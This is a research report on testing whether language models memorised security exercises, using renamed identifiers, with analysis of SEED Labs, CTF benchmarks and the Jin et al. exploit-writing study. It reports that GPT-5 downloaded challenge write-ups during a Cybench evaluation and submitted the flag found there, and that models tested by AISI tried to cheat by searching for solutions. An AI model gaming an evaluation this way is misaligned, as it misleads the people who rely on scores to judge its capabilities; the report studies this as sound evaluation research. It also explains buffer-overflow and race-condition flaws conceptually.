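# Renaming identifiers to test whether language models memorise security exercises

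## Exploit-writing tests and the problem of memorised solutions

Large language models produce text and source code, and developers train them on very large collections of both. In recent years, researchers, AI companies and government institutes have tested whether these models can also attack software. Many of the tests use published exercises from university courses and security competitions, and many of those exercises also have published solutions. A model that answers correctly may therefore have worked out the solution from the program it received, or it may have reproduced one from its training data.

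Renaming identifiers helps check whether a model has memorised an exercise's solution. The tester changes the names of variables and functions, leaves everything else the same, and gives the model both versions. A lower score on the renamed version suggests that the model relied on something other than what the program does, possibly but not necessarily a memorised solution.

### Flaws, exploits and flags

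A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets somebody make it do something it should not, such as reveal private data or run an outsider's commands. A standard teaching example is the buffer overflow. *Buffer Overflow Attack Lab* (Du, 2016) defines it as an attempt by a program to write data beyond the boundary of a buffer, the block of memory meant to hold that data. The excess data lands in neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls that data may be able to change which instructions the program runs next. Code or input that uses a vulnerability like this is called an exploit.

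*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes an exploit, which shows that an attacker could do harm with a bug, from a "proof-of-concept", which shows only that the bug is reachable or reproducible. In an exploit-writing evaluation, the model gets a flawed program, often with its source code, and must produce a working exploit in a closed environment.

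Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are a related kind of test. They come from competitions in which security specialists and students attack a vulnerable system or examine files until they recover a secret text, called the flag. Cybench, a widely used set of these challenges for language models, contains 40 tasks from four competitions. Some CTFs require an exploit, while others require cryptography or working out what an unfamiliar file does.

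The most direct way to score an exploit is to run it and look for its effect. On CVE-Bench, a set of tests built on publicly catalogued flaws, the model has to cause a specific change on a target server, such as creating a particular file, and a scoring program keeps checking for it. ExploitBench, which Cheng and colleagues used on Anthropic's models, splits the work into 16 capabilities and verifies each one automatically. A CTF is simpler to score because the grader only has to compare the submitted text with the correct flag. Graders can also compare the model's code with a reference solution. Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, solved each of their exercises by hand and then counted the errors in the model's code that kept the exploit from working. An error count gives more detail than a pass or a fail, but it depends more on the grader's judgement.

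How a test is scored also affects what a model could gain from memory. The flag of an old competition challenge is usually a fixed string, so a model could in principle submit it without attempting the challenge. ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built on flaws that developers have since repaired, prevents this by generating the flag during the test. ExploitBench repeats its most demanding checks under randomised memory layouts, so an exploit that contains a copied memory address fails. These precautions do not stop a model from reusing remembered exploit code that computes the changing values as it runs.

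### Why testers use public exercises

SEED Labs are a public set of university teaching exercises in computer security, each built around a known flaw. Wenliang Du developed them at Syracuse University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The exercise in Du's *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability Lab* (2009) is meant to give students first-hand experience of a flaw they have met in class. According to *SEEDLabs*, an entry in csdiy.wiki's online guide to computing courses, 1,050 institutions use the material.

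Teaching exercises save a great deal of work for anyone testing a language model. A tester who starts from a new program has to find or plant a flaw, prove that an attacker can use it, and write a solution to grade against. A teaching exercise already provides all three. Jin and colleagues gave a similar reason for choosing five SEED Labs, saying that their well-documented flaws and carefully designed programs make them a reliable standard of comparison. Public exercises also let other researchers repeat the test on the same material.

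The same publicity spreads the solutions. Du's 2009 licence allows anyone to copy, distribute and modify the lab sheet, and teachers have done so. Swarthmore, for example, built a course assignment on SEED Labs with its own story around the task. Students then publish their work. *Buffer Overflow* (Nie, 2020) is a public report on one lab that begins by explaining how a program's memory is laid out. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a coursework repository that links back to the same lab.

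After a CTF ends, competitors and organisers also commonly post write-ups explaining how they solved its challenges. Benchmark repositories then collect challenges in one place for testers, sometimes with the solutions included.

Model developers collect much of their training data from public web pages and code repositories, so the data may include any of this material. Outsiders can seldom check whether it includes a particular page. Jin and colleagues wrote only that models "may have been trained on SEED Labs", so they made a second version of each exercise with the names replaced.

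Some developers deliberately train models on solutions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists Cipher, a model trained on 300 write-ups from HackTheBox, a platform for security practice. The survey also describes CTF platforms as now being used both to test models and to train them. A developer who trains a model on write-ups may well want to teach it general skill, but the results of any later test that uses the same challenges are hard to interpret.

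### Four kinds of remembered content

To say that a model "remembered" a solution can mean at least four things, and they differ in what they imply about its ability.

The model may have memorised the final answer, such as the flag of a past challenge. Repeating the flag shows no useful ability, because the model can do it without solving the challenge and the flag has no use elsewhere.

The other end is general knowledge of the flaw type, such as what a buffer overflow is, why it is dangerous and which defences exist against it. This knowledge also comes from training data, but it applies to programs the model has never seen, and it is what SEED Labs set out to teach human students. A test that gave no credit for it would fail most professionals. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with human experts in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*,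 observing that most people who find and exploit flaws reuse known classes of flaw rather than invent new techniques.

The full solution code for the exercise is an intermediate case. The argument for ignoring it is that recalling it doesn't show how the model would do on a program with no published exploit. The argument for counting it is that many machines run old versions of software for months after a fix is available, and a remembered exploit for a known flaw may still work on them. This matters when estimating the harm a model could do in the near term. But attackers can often find the published exploit with a web search, in which case the model perhaps saves them only some time and effort.

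A memorised method for a particular exercise is harder to classify. The model remembers the steps of a write-up in order, but not the code. Like a student who has read a worked example, it still has to fit those steps to the program, work out sizes and positions, and notice when something has gone wrong. If it can apply the steps to a different program with the same type of flaw, it has something close to general knowledge, while a method that works only on the original exercise is closer to stored code. Testers cannot distinguish these cases from a score on the original exercise, so they have to change something.

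### Contamination, recall and lookup

Three terms need to be kept separate, partly because the literature does not always do so.

A test item is contaminated for a model if the item or its solution is in the model's training data. For example, a SEED Lab is contaminated if that data includes a student's report on the lab, even if the model cannot reproduce a line of the report.

Recall happens during the test, when the model produces all or part of a solution from its training data instead of working it out from the program given. A clear example would be a model that states the correct flag before it has opened any of the challenge files. Recall requires contamination but does not always follow from it, because models reproduce some of their training data closely and much of it not at all.

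Lookup means finding a published solution while the test is running. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found in its own records that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded write-ups of a Cybench challenge, searched them for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found. A model does not need to remember a solution to look it up, so the solution can have appeared long after the model's training ended. The remedy is to cut off or restrict internet access, but this is not always enough, because solutions can be left in the test environment. CAISI discovered that a configuration file for one Cybench task contained the solution by accident.

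CAISI calls this problem "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "training data contamination". This report calls the first "lookup" and uses "contamination" only for the second.

### Who relies on the scores

Whether a model remembered a solution or worked it out matters most to people who use test scores to judge how dangerous or useful the model is. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged that this Chinese model, whose parameters anyone can download, probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any such model at its release. It placed GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. This judgement rested partly on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 challenges where the scores were 39.3% and 65.6%. Both tests are public. CAISI described a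 software-engineering benchmark that it had created itself as "uncontaminated".

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar comparison for policymakers and network defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that downloadable models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months, and treats that period as the time defenders have to prepare. Such comparisons might still hold if recall raised all models' scores equally, but there is no particular reason to expect that, since companies train on different data.

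People also cite scores when arguing about whether developers exaggerate their models' capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although Anthropic had presented its model as exceptionally dangerous. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's findings on lookup, state that a score becomes less useful for decisions about real use if a model can raise it without improving at the skill in question. Cheng and colleagues add that misjudging models has more serious consequences as the models become more capable. An evaluator who attributes every success to memory could also overlook a real danger.

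### What developers and institutes have said about their own tests

The plainest statement of this problem from a developer came from Anthropic in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had come close to the top of most of the company's existing security benchmarks, and that scores on previously known flaws make it hard to tell new capabilities from cases where the model "simply remembered the solution". When they asked the model to exploit a set of known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, it referred in "a few cases" to walkthroughs that others had published. Recall may have played a part, but it is unclear how large a part, because a model can mention a walkthrough and still build the exploit from the code in front of it.

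Anthropic responded by turning to flaws that nobody had reported before. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that finds such a flaw must have genuinely discovered it, because the flaw cannot have been in the training data. This is true of the flaw itself, but they acknowledge that the techniques for exploiting it may still be familiar. On the account given above, knowing those techniques counts as ability. The company also still uses known flaws as evidence. They appear in the report as supplementary data, and the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results that Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026 are based on repaired flaws. For a third benchmark, on programs that manage digital currency, Cheng and colleagues used only 12 exploits that became public after the latest training cut-off among the models compared.

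Other testers have chosen their material to avoid memorised solutions. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven security competitions in 2025, partly, it said, because the challenges were new and the answers could not have been in the training data. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) took its challenges from a set called XBOW to keep contamination low. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI systems, lists avoiding training-set contamination among its design principles.

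Public institutes have written more about lookup than about recall. CAISI published the examples above in late 2025, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that behaviour such as searching online for solutions could lead evaluations to overstate what a model can do. Lookup is easier to document because a download leaves a trace in the test log. Recall happens inside the model, so testers have to infer it from how the score changes when they alter the exercise.

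### Names and behaviour

The test renames identifiers, which are the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and classes. A variable holds a value, and a function is a piece of code that other parts of the program can call. The names help human readers. A programmer who stores a customer's age might call the variable `age`, but the program would run the same way if every occurrence were changed to `var1`.

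Many SEED exercises are written in C. When a compiler translates a typical C program into machine instructions, it replaces the names of ordinary variables with positions in memory. Some names have to stay, especially those of functions defined outside the program, because code elsewhere uses the same names. If those are kept and every other name is replaced consistently, the program accepts the same inputs and produces the same results.

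Renaming identifiers preserves a program's behaviour, including security flaws of the kind that SEED Labs teach. An input that overflowed a buffer before the renaming will still overflow it afterwards. The renamed exercise therefore poses the same security problem as the original, but its text no longer matches the published copies word for word.

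## How renaming works and what a drop in score can mean

Renaming identifiers to test recall takes more care than running a code editor's rename command. A badly renamed program may lose its security flaw, and the instructions that come with it may still contain the old names.

### Renaming a program step by step

The tester starts by running the source code through a parser, which separates the code into names, symbols and quoted text and works out which names refer to the same thing. A plain find-and-replace would break many programs. The SEED buffer-overflow program, for example, has a variable `str` and also uses `strcpy`, a standard C function for copying text. Replacing "str" with "var1" everywhere would produce `var1cpy`, which does not exist. Some versions of the program also use a variable `badfile` to read a file named "badfile". The tester can rename the variable but has to keep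 the quoted file name, or the program will look for a file that is not on the disk.

From the parser's output, the tester can list every identifier and set aside the names that have to stay, such as `strcpy` and `main`, the function where a C program starts. The tester then replaces each remaining name wherever it occurs. Each new name must not already be in use in that part of the program. If the program already has a variable `var1`, giving another variable the same name might stop the program from compiling. The program might also compile but read or change the wrong value, which could remove the flaw or replace it with a new one.

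Exercises also come with instructions and build files, which may mention the old names. Montana State University's *Lab 04*, an adaptation of the SEED exercise, explains the flaw by referring to the buffer in `bof()`. If the tester renames only the code, the model still sees the old name and has to guess which function the instructions mean. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Do LLMs Consider Security?* when they gave models programming questions containing flawed code. Their software changed variable names throughout each question's code to dummy names such as `VAR_0`. One of the researchers then went through all 150 questions by hand to make the wording match.

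The last step is to rebuild the program and confirm that the flaw remains. Ordinary inputs should produce the same output as before, and the reference solution should still work. For a stricter check on C programs, the tester can compile both versions without debugging information and compare the machine instructions, which should normally be identical. Python and JavaScript programs can look up some names while they run, so a renamed program may behave differently even though it looks correct.

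These checks are especially important if a language model does the renaming. In *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2025) asked a model to rewrite flawed functions using at least two of 18 kinds of edit, including renaming, while keeping the behaviour and the flaw. Only 84.5% of the results were syntactically correct. The researchers did not check whether the flaws had survived, because they considered the method's design to guarantee it. They did use a second model to look for flaws in other functions, which the first model had written from scratch. The second model confirmed none of those flaws, but it also confirmed none for most flaw types in the original dataset, which people had checked by hand. Running the reference solution avoids relying on a model to detect the flaw.

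### An example from SEED Labs

The flawed function in SEED Labs' *Buffer Overflow Attack Lab (Server Version)* is only a few lines long. Without its comments, it reads:

```c
int bof(char *str)
{
    char buffer[BUF_SIZE];
    strcpy(buffer, str);
    return 1;
}
```

With placeholder names for the function and its variables, it becomes:

```c
int function1(char *var1)
{
    char var2[BUF_SIZE];
    strcpy(var2, var1);
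    return 1;
}
```

In both versions, `strcpy` copies the text into the buffer without checking whether it fits. `BUF_SIZE` is a constant whose value can be set in a build file, so a tester who renamed it would have to change the build file too.

The original listing also has a comment directly above the copying line that identifies the line's buffer overflow problem. Jin and colleagues removed such guiding comments from both versions of their exercises, reasoning that real code is unlikely to contain them. Removing them from both versions also makes the scores easier to compare. If only the renamed version had lost its comments, a lower score could have come from the missing comments as well as the missing names.

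### What renaming leaves in place

Somebody who had completed this lab would probably recognise the renamed version. In both the older copy that Nie used and a more recent course page, *Lab: Buffer Overflow Attack*, the full program reads up to 517 bytes from a file called "badfile", passes them to the flawed function, and prints "Returned Properly" at the end. Renaming leaves the number, the file name and the message unchanged. The copies differ in other details, such as the buffer size, which is 12 bytes in Nie's copy and 100 by default in the newer one.

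SEED Labs notes in a program comment that instructors can change the buffer size each year so that students cannot reuse past solutions. This can stop a stored solution from working, though the exercise remains easy to recognise. Renaming makes the exercise harder to recognise, but a model that still recognises it can submit a remembered solution unchanged, because new names don't stop the old solution from working.

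Some of the removed names may also have been hints. "Bof" appears to be short for "buffer overflow", and the flawed function in SEED Labs' *Return-to-libc Attack Lab* has the same name, although that program reads its input differently. A model could use this hint without remembering a solution to either exercise. Without it, the model has to find the flawed function from the code, and its score may fall for that reason alone. The effect is probably small in such a short program, especially since `strcpy` is a well-known warning sign and the instructions usually name the flaw. Such a hint would help much more in a program with hundreds of functions.

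### Choosing the new names

Placeholder names are only one option. The table shows six ways of renaming the variable `buffer`, with made-up examples.

| Naming scheme | Possible new name | What happens to the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | `var2` | It disappears, but the name still looks like a variable |
| Random strings | `qzkfw` | It disappears, and the name looks unusual |
| Look-alike strings | `lIl1I` | It disappears, and the names are easy to confuse |
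| Terms from another field | `invoice` | An irrelevant meaning replaces it |
| Misleading names | `file_size` | A false meaning replaces it |
| Natural synonyms | `storage` | It stays roughly the same |

Natural synonyms keep the program readable, so they should have the least effect on a model's ability to solve the exercise. But they also preserve much of the old names' meaning, which may make the exercise easier to recognise. Random and look-alike strings can give the model more to read and more chances to copy a name incorrectly. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and a common word such as "buffer" may be a single token while a random string takes several.

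Misleading names are the least suitable for measuring recall because they add a new difficulty. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) cites earlier research in which misleading names reduced performance on code analysis more than random strings did. In a separate case study, Guzmán Lorenzo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on programs with wrong names. The model corrected the names from the program's structure when the code was readable, but when the code had also been scrambled to make it hard to follow, it kept wrong names in its reconstructed version in every baseline run. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, it did so while describing the operation correctly in a comment or explanation. The study covered only two small programs, and the same person designed the tests and scored the comments. Still, it illustrates how a model can understand code and still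 be affected by its names.

### Estimating recall from two scores

A simple model makes the relationship between recall and the score drop clearer. Let r be the chance that a model succeeds by recalling a solution, and let w be the chance that it succeeds when it does not recall one. Its overall success rate S is then:

S = r + (1 − r)w

The model recalls a solution in a share r of its attempts. It has to work the solution out in the rest, and it succeeds in a share w of those. The tester can measure S for each version of the exercise but cannot observe r or w directly. Estimating r requires two assumptions: that renaming reduces recall to zero, and that it leaves w unchanged. The score on the renamed version then equals w. Substituting it into the equation and rearranging gives:

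r = (S_original − S_renamed) / (1 − S_renamed)

The following three cases are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of attempts on the original and 40% on the renamed version. The formula gives r = 0.2/0.6, or one third. This value is larger than the 20-point drop in score because the model would have solved some of the recalled exercises anyway.

The same scores can arise without recall. Suppose the model works out every solution it gives, but the meaningless names make the program harder to understand, so w falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The formula still gives one third, although the correct value is zero.

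In the remaining case, the model recognises the exercise despite the new names, so r is 0.5 and w is 0.2 in both versions. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 both times. Because the score doesn't drop, the formula gives zero, even though half of all attempts succeed through recall and those make up five sixths of the successes.

It's possible to write the drop without either assumption. If r′ and w′ are the values after renaming, then:

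S_original − S_renamed = (r − r′)(1 − w) + (1 − r′)(w − w′)

The part with r − r′ comes from lost recall, and the part with w − w′ comes from lost ability. A tester who has only the two scores knows the sum but not the size of each part. The formula for r gives too low a value if some recall survives and ability is unchanged, and too high a value if recall disappears but ability falls. The two errors can cancel out.

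Averaging over exercises can hide recall as well. Suppose a test has two exercises, one the model could always solve without recall and one it never could. If it recalls the solution to the easy exercise and nothing about the hard one, it scores 50% before and after renaming. The formula gives zero, even though every success on the original version came from recall. A drop in score can therefore reveal recall only on exercises the model would otherwise sometimes fail.

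A drop in score is also harder to interpret when there are few exercises. On a set of five, a fall from 60% to 40% means one fewer solved exercise, which could easily happen by chance if the tester tries each version once. The formula also treats recall as complete or absent, but a model can recall part of a solution, such as the method.

### Whether ability stays the same

There is good reason to doubt that renaming leaves w unchanged, because language models seem to rely on names much as human readers do. Guzmán Lorenzo cites a study in which removing meaningful names severely reduced models' performance on tasks that depend on understanding what code is for. Writing an exploit partly requires that understanding, because the model must work out where outside input enters the program and where it ends up. Losing the names could make this much harder in several thousand lines of code, though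 it is easy under any names when only three variables are in view.

A fall in w is still informative. Security specialists sometimes have to work on a compiled program without its original names, so a model that does poorly without names has a real limitation, though a different one from depending on memorised solutions.

Renaming also makes the text itself less typical. Sajadi and colleagues justify their edits with two measures from research on data leakage. One is n-gram overlap, the share of short runs of consecutive tokens that a text has in common with another text, such as the training data. The other is negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, the average is:

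NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given all earlier tokens)

If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the average negative log-likelihood per token is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the probability is one eighth, the average is about 2.08. Memorised text tends to have a low value because the model can predict what comes next. Edits such as renaming reduce n-gram overlap and raise the negative log-likelihood, and Sajadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits reduce the influence of memorisation.

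The same figures could also mean that renaming merely made unfamiliar code look strange. Sajadi and colleagues say that the edits make code "less 'natural' to the model". Programmers tend to choose similar names in similar situations, so ordinary code is easy to predict even when the model has never seen that particular program. `VAR_0` is harder to predict than a conventional name whether or not the model has memorised the program, so one would expect a higher negative log-likelihood in both cases. Renaming a program that the model could not have seen would show how much of the increase comes from strangeness alone.

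The scores that Sajadi and colleagues report are also inconclusive. The three models they tested warned about flaws in an average of 30% of unchanged questions and 13.7% of changed ones, but the two sets contained different questions. Other users had publicly pointed out every flaw in the unchanged set, but not in the changed set, so the flaws in the unchanged set may have been easier to notice. The researchers also made other edits, such as inserting code that never runs, so even a comparison of the same questions would not have isolated the effect of renaming.

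### Whether recall disappears

The assumption that renaming reduces r to zero is also doubtful. A model may recognise an exercise from its structure, constants or messages. It may also infer from the code what `function1` does and connect the function to a familiar exercise. Claude Opus 4.6 made this kind of inference from code when it corrected wrong names in readable programs.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence that contamination can survive a change of wording. They rewrote HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with different names, coding styles and implementations, and trained two sizes of CodeLlama on the result. On the original tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 32.9% to 67.7% and the larger model's from 36.0% to 81.1%. Training on the original tasks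 instead raised both scores to 100%.

Putting those figures into the formula for r, with the score before training as an estimate of w, gives recall of 1 after training on the originals, about 0.7 after training the larger model on rewritten tasks, and about 0.5 for the smaller one. The calculation is rough because the training may also have improved the models' general programming. Rewriting seems to have considerably reduced the benefit of contamination but not removed it, although the edits went well beyond renaming. Translating the tasks into another programming language, C, reduced the benefit further, with scores of 45.7% and 48.2%.

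Yang and colleagues trained on the rewritten version and tested on the original, while a renaming test usually does the reverse. The amount of training may also be unrealistic. A model trained on rewritten copies of one small test set is likely to recall more of that set than a model would recall of an exercise covered by a few student reports among billions of pages. The experiment shows that a benefit can carry over between versions, but not how much recall survives renaming in any particular exercise.

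Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured memorisation from near-duplicates more closely. They inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into training data, along with altered copies, then tested how reliably they could tell from the model's output probabilities that a passage had been included. From this they calculated the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in the figures they highlight, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

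For comparison, renaming changes five of the 25 names, symbols and other elements in the short SEED excerpt above, or 20%. The comparison is loose because models split code into tokens differently. Renaming also follows a regular pattern, whereas Shilov and colleagues chose replacement positions at random. They altered the training copies rather than the text at test time, and used small models, with roughly one to three billion parameters. Their result applies more directly to how models memorise an exercise, since every slightly different course page and student copy can strengthen a model's memory of the same SEED program.

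Shilov and colleagues also found that memorisation depended mainly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning. Replacing tokens with words that fitted the context preserved barely more memorisation than replacing them with words that did not. This somewhat supports renaming, which removes shared tokens but leaves library calls, punctuation and fixed strings in place. The finding is weaker evidence about whether a model remembers a method than about whether it has memorised particular passages, because it could have learned the method from write-ups with little wording in common.

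In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied copies with little wording in common. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items so close in content to a test task that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Every task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one. In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list but use different names and procedures.

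Developers usually try to remove test items from training data by searching for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues applied seven such filtering methods to the MBPP duplicates, which together removed only 0.57% of them. A method designed to detect copied code despite name changes removed 0.21% by itself, so most of the duplicates must differ in more than names. Even when a developer truthfully reports filtering out a public exercise, many versions of it may therefore remain in the data.

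Spiesberger and colleagues tested how such duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP tasks and testing it on both halves. Exact copies raised the score by 16.6 percentage points on the tasks they covered and by only 2.4 points on the others. Semantic duplicates, which word the tasks differently, raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gains are quite uncertain, but semantic duplicates apparently helped about as much on the other tasks as on the ones they covered.

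This complicates the division between r and w. A model that has seen many variants of a buffer-overflow exercise may also improve on new variants, and renaming one of them would not remove that improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it extends to unseen items in the same test but not to related tests. The gain on MBPP did extend to a related test, since the score on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may have learned some useful programming skill from the duplicates, which a test of ability ought to count.

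### How well contamination remedies work

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested both assumptions under controlled conditions. Their tests covered science, general knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics and reading, but not code. They selected ten models that three detection methods had found to be uncontaminated by the tests, trained them on the test questions, and compared 20 ways of changing the questions to counter the effect of this training.

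Their two measures correspond closely to the assumptions behind the recall formula. "Fidelity" is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change. This is a stricter test than whether w stays the same, because a model can keep the same average while getting different questions right. "Resistance" is the share of changed questions on which the contaminated and uncontaminated models get the same result. If recall no longer has any effect, resistance should be 1.

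Replacing words with synonyms is probably the closest of the 20 methods to renaming with natural names. Its fidelity ranged from 0.864 to 0.964, so even this mild edit changed the result on roughly 4% to 14% of questions for models that had nothing to recall. On four of the five tests, its resistance was hardly better than with unedited questions. For example, on a set of science questions with mild contamination, resistance was 0.924 with synonyms and 0.923 without. Both values are high because many answers did not change after contamination, so the difference between them is more informative than their size. Synonyms helped somewhat more on RepliQA, a reading test about invented people and events, raising resistance from 0.709 to 0.773.

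Larger changes protected better against recall but altered the test more. When Sun and colleagues had a language model write new questions that required analysis of the same topics, resistance on a general-knowledge test reached 0.970 under mild contamination, but fidelity fell to 0.666. The new questions could be much harder than the originals. No method that kept the questions' meaning significantly improved resistance on all five tests, and none of the 20 methods did well on both resistance and fidelity.

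Renaming may work better on code than on English text, because a tester can confirm exactly that a renamed program still behaves as before, and no such exact check exists for a reworded English sentence. But identical behaviour does not guarantee equal difficulty for a model. Sun and colleagues also criticise studies that judge a remedy by how far a contaminated model's score falls, because the fall means little without the score of an uncontaminated version of the same model. People who test commercial models almost never have an uncontaminated version.

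## The SEED Labs experiment on exploit writing

Jin and colleagues used renaming to test exploit writing on five SEED Labs, and they also had no uncontaminated models. Their five-page paper appeared in the workshop proceedings of the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They call the work preliminary, but also the first systematic study of how well language models write exploits.

### Five labs in two versions

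The labs cover a range of common flaws. In the buffer-overflow lab, the attacker's data includes instructions for the program to run. The return-to-libc lab has the same type of flaw, but the attacker redirects the program to existing functions in the standard C library. In the format-string lab, a program treats outside text as a template for printing, so special codes in the text can read or change memory. In the race-condition lab, a program checks a file and then uses it, and the attacker swaps the file between the two steps. The Dirty COW lab covers a race condition in the Linux kernel that became public in 2016 and let ordinary users change files they were only allowed to read. Jin and colleagues left out two other SEED Labs because solutions to them would have been hard to verify automatically.

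Each model attempted every lab in two versions, one with the original names and one with placeholder names that the researchers inserted by hand. The paper does not include the wording of the opening request, so the renamed programs may have come with a description that identified the lab.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and three smaller models that they ran themselves: Llama3 (8 billion parameters), Dolphin-Mistral (7 billion) and Dolphin-Phi (2.7 billion). They name GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o-mini in the abstract and conclusion, probably by mistake, since the methods section and both results charts list GPT-4o-mini and the paper has no results for GPT-4.

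A script prompted the model for a solution and passed the answer to a helper model, GPT-4o, which wrote a new prompt explaining how to improve the exploit. This repeated for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if GPT-4o judged that no further improvement was possible. The researchers then compared the final code with their own solution and counted the errors, with zero errors meaning success.

### Error counts and successes

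Jin and colleagues do not state how often each model tried each lab, but their figures suggest one attempt per version of the lab. They describe an error in 30% of buffer-overflow attempts as affecting "3 out of 10 attempts", which matches five models trying two versions once each. The charts also have one error count for each combination of model, lab and version. The experiment therefore seems to consist of 50 attempts, 25 on each version.

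| Model | Errors on the five original labs | Errors on the five renamed labs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama3 | 13 | 15 | +2 |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| Dolphin-Phi | 12 | 17 | +5 |
| All models | 47 | 58 | +11 |

These are the totals printed on the charts. The individual counts for the renamed labs add up to 59 instead of 58, so at least one number is wrong.

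Three attempts on the original labs (12%) succeeded, meaning they had no errors, while every attempt on a renamed lab had at least one error. The successes came from the format-string and race-condition labs. Only one of the ten format-string attempts would have made the program crash, which appears to have been the goal there, so the other two successes presumably came from the race-condition lab. A crash is a modest goal, closer to a proof-of-concept than to an exploit under the distinction that Cheng and colleagues draw.

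Neither the error counts nor the success rates support Jin and colleagues' report that performance dropped for all five models. After renaming, GPT-4o made fewer errors and GPT-4o-mini made the same number. The models had only three successes between them on the original labs, so at least two of the five had none, and their success rates could not fall.

GPT-4o's results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. It produced no working exploits for the five renamed labs, but it made only six errors across them. Since every lab had at least one error, four had one and the fifth had two, so four of the exploits were one correction away from working.

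The fall from three successes to none could easily be chance. In three cases a model solved the original lab and failed on the renamed one, and the reverse never happened. If renaming had no effect, each case would have been equally likely to go either way, and all three would show a drop one time in eight. The recall formula gives a value of 12%, but it depends on the same three attempts. The error counts rose by an average of 2.2 per model, but the standard error was about 1.5, so an average effect of zero is still quite plausible.

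### Names or memorised solutions

Jin and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop they report. Names may be important for writing exploits, or some models may have trained on SEED Labs material. They suspect Dolphin-Mistral did, because it made the fewest errors of any model on the original labs but twice as many after renaming.

Both explanations predict more errors on the renamed labs, and the experiment includes no comparison that could distinguish them. Testing the models on a lab they had not seen, with and without its ordinary names, would have provided that comparison, because they could not have recalled the solution.

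The differences between models slightly favour names as the explanation. All three small models got worse, and neither OpenAI model did. A weaker model plausibly relies more on meaningful names, while a stronger one can follow a short program without them. Contamination alone would not obviously cause this pattern, since OpenAI presumably trained on at least as much public web text as the developers of the small models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have recognised the labs despite the new names, which would also explain why their scores did not fall. The two models with the largest increases are both from the Dolphin family. Related models often share training data, so SEED material in that data could explain both increases.

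Some of the differences are probably just noise. GPT-4o made two fewer errors after the renaming, presumably by chance, since meaningless names are unlikely to help a model. Llama3's increase of two may also be chance. Dolphin-Mistral's increase of six is harder to dismiss, but the researchers singled out this model after seeing that it had the best score on the original labs. The best of five scores is usually partly luck, so Dolphin-Mistral would probably do somewhat worse on a second try even with the original names. Running the original labs several times would have shown how much worse.

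It's also unclear why the models solved some labs and not others. The solution to the race-condition lab looks much the same on every machine, as does text that crashes the format-string program, so a model could copy either from a write-up and it would probably work. Solutions to the buffer-overflow and return-to-libc labs contain sizes and addresses that depend on how the program was built, so a copied solution would usually fail. Recall could therefore explain why the successes came from the race-condition and format-string labs. But those labs would also be easier for a model that works out its own solutions, because they require little or no arithmetic.

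### Errors that suggest imitation

Most failed exploits had roughly the right form but had errors in the details. Every return-to-libc attempt had a wrong size, and half also had wrong or missing addresses, although Jin and colleagues indicate that they had supplied the addresses. In the buffer-overflow lab, 60% of attempts made one section of the input too short and 30% put two parts in the wrong order.

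The attacks that depend on timing had a different problem. They rarely work the first time, so an exploit has to repeat them, but 60% of race-condition attempts and 60% of Dirty COW attempts did not. The same share of race-condition attempts omitted a step needed to prepare for another try. Some of these did repeat the attack, and some that included the step did not, so the models apparently did not link the two. In the Dirty COW lab, 60% of attempts added locks, which prevent the interference between parts of a program that the attack needs.

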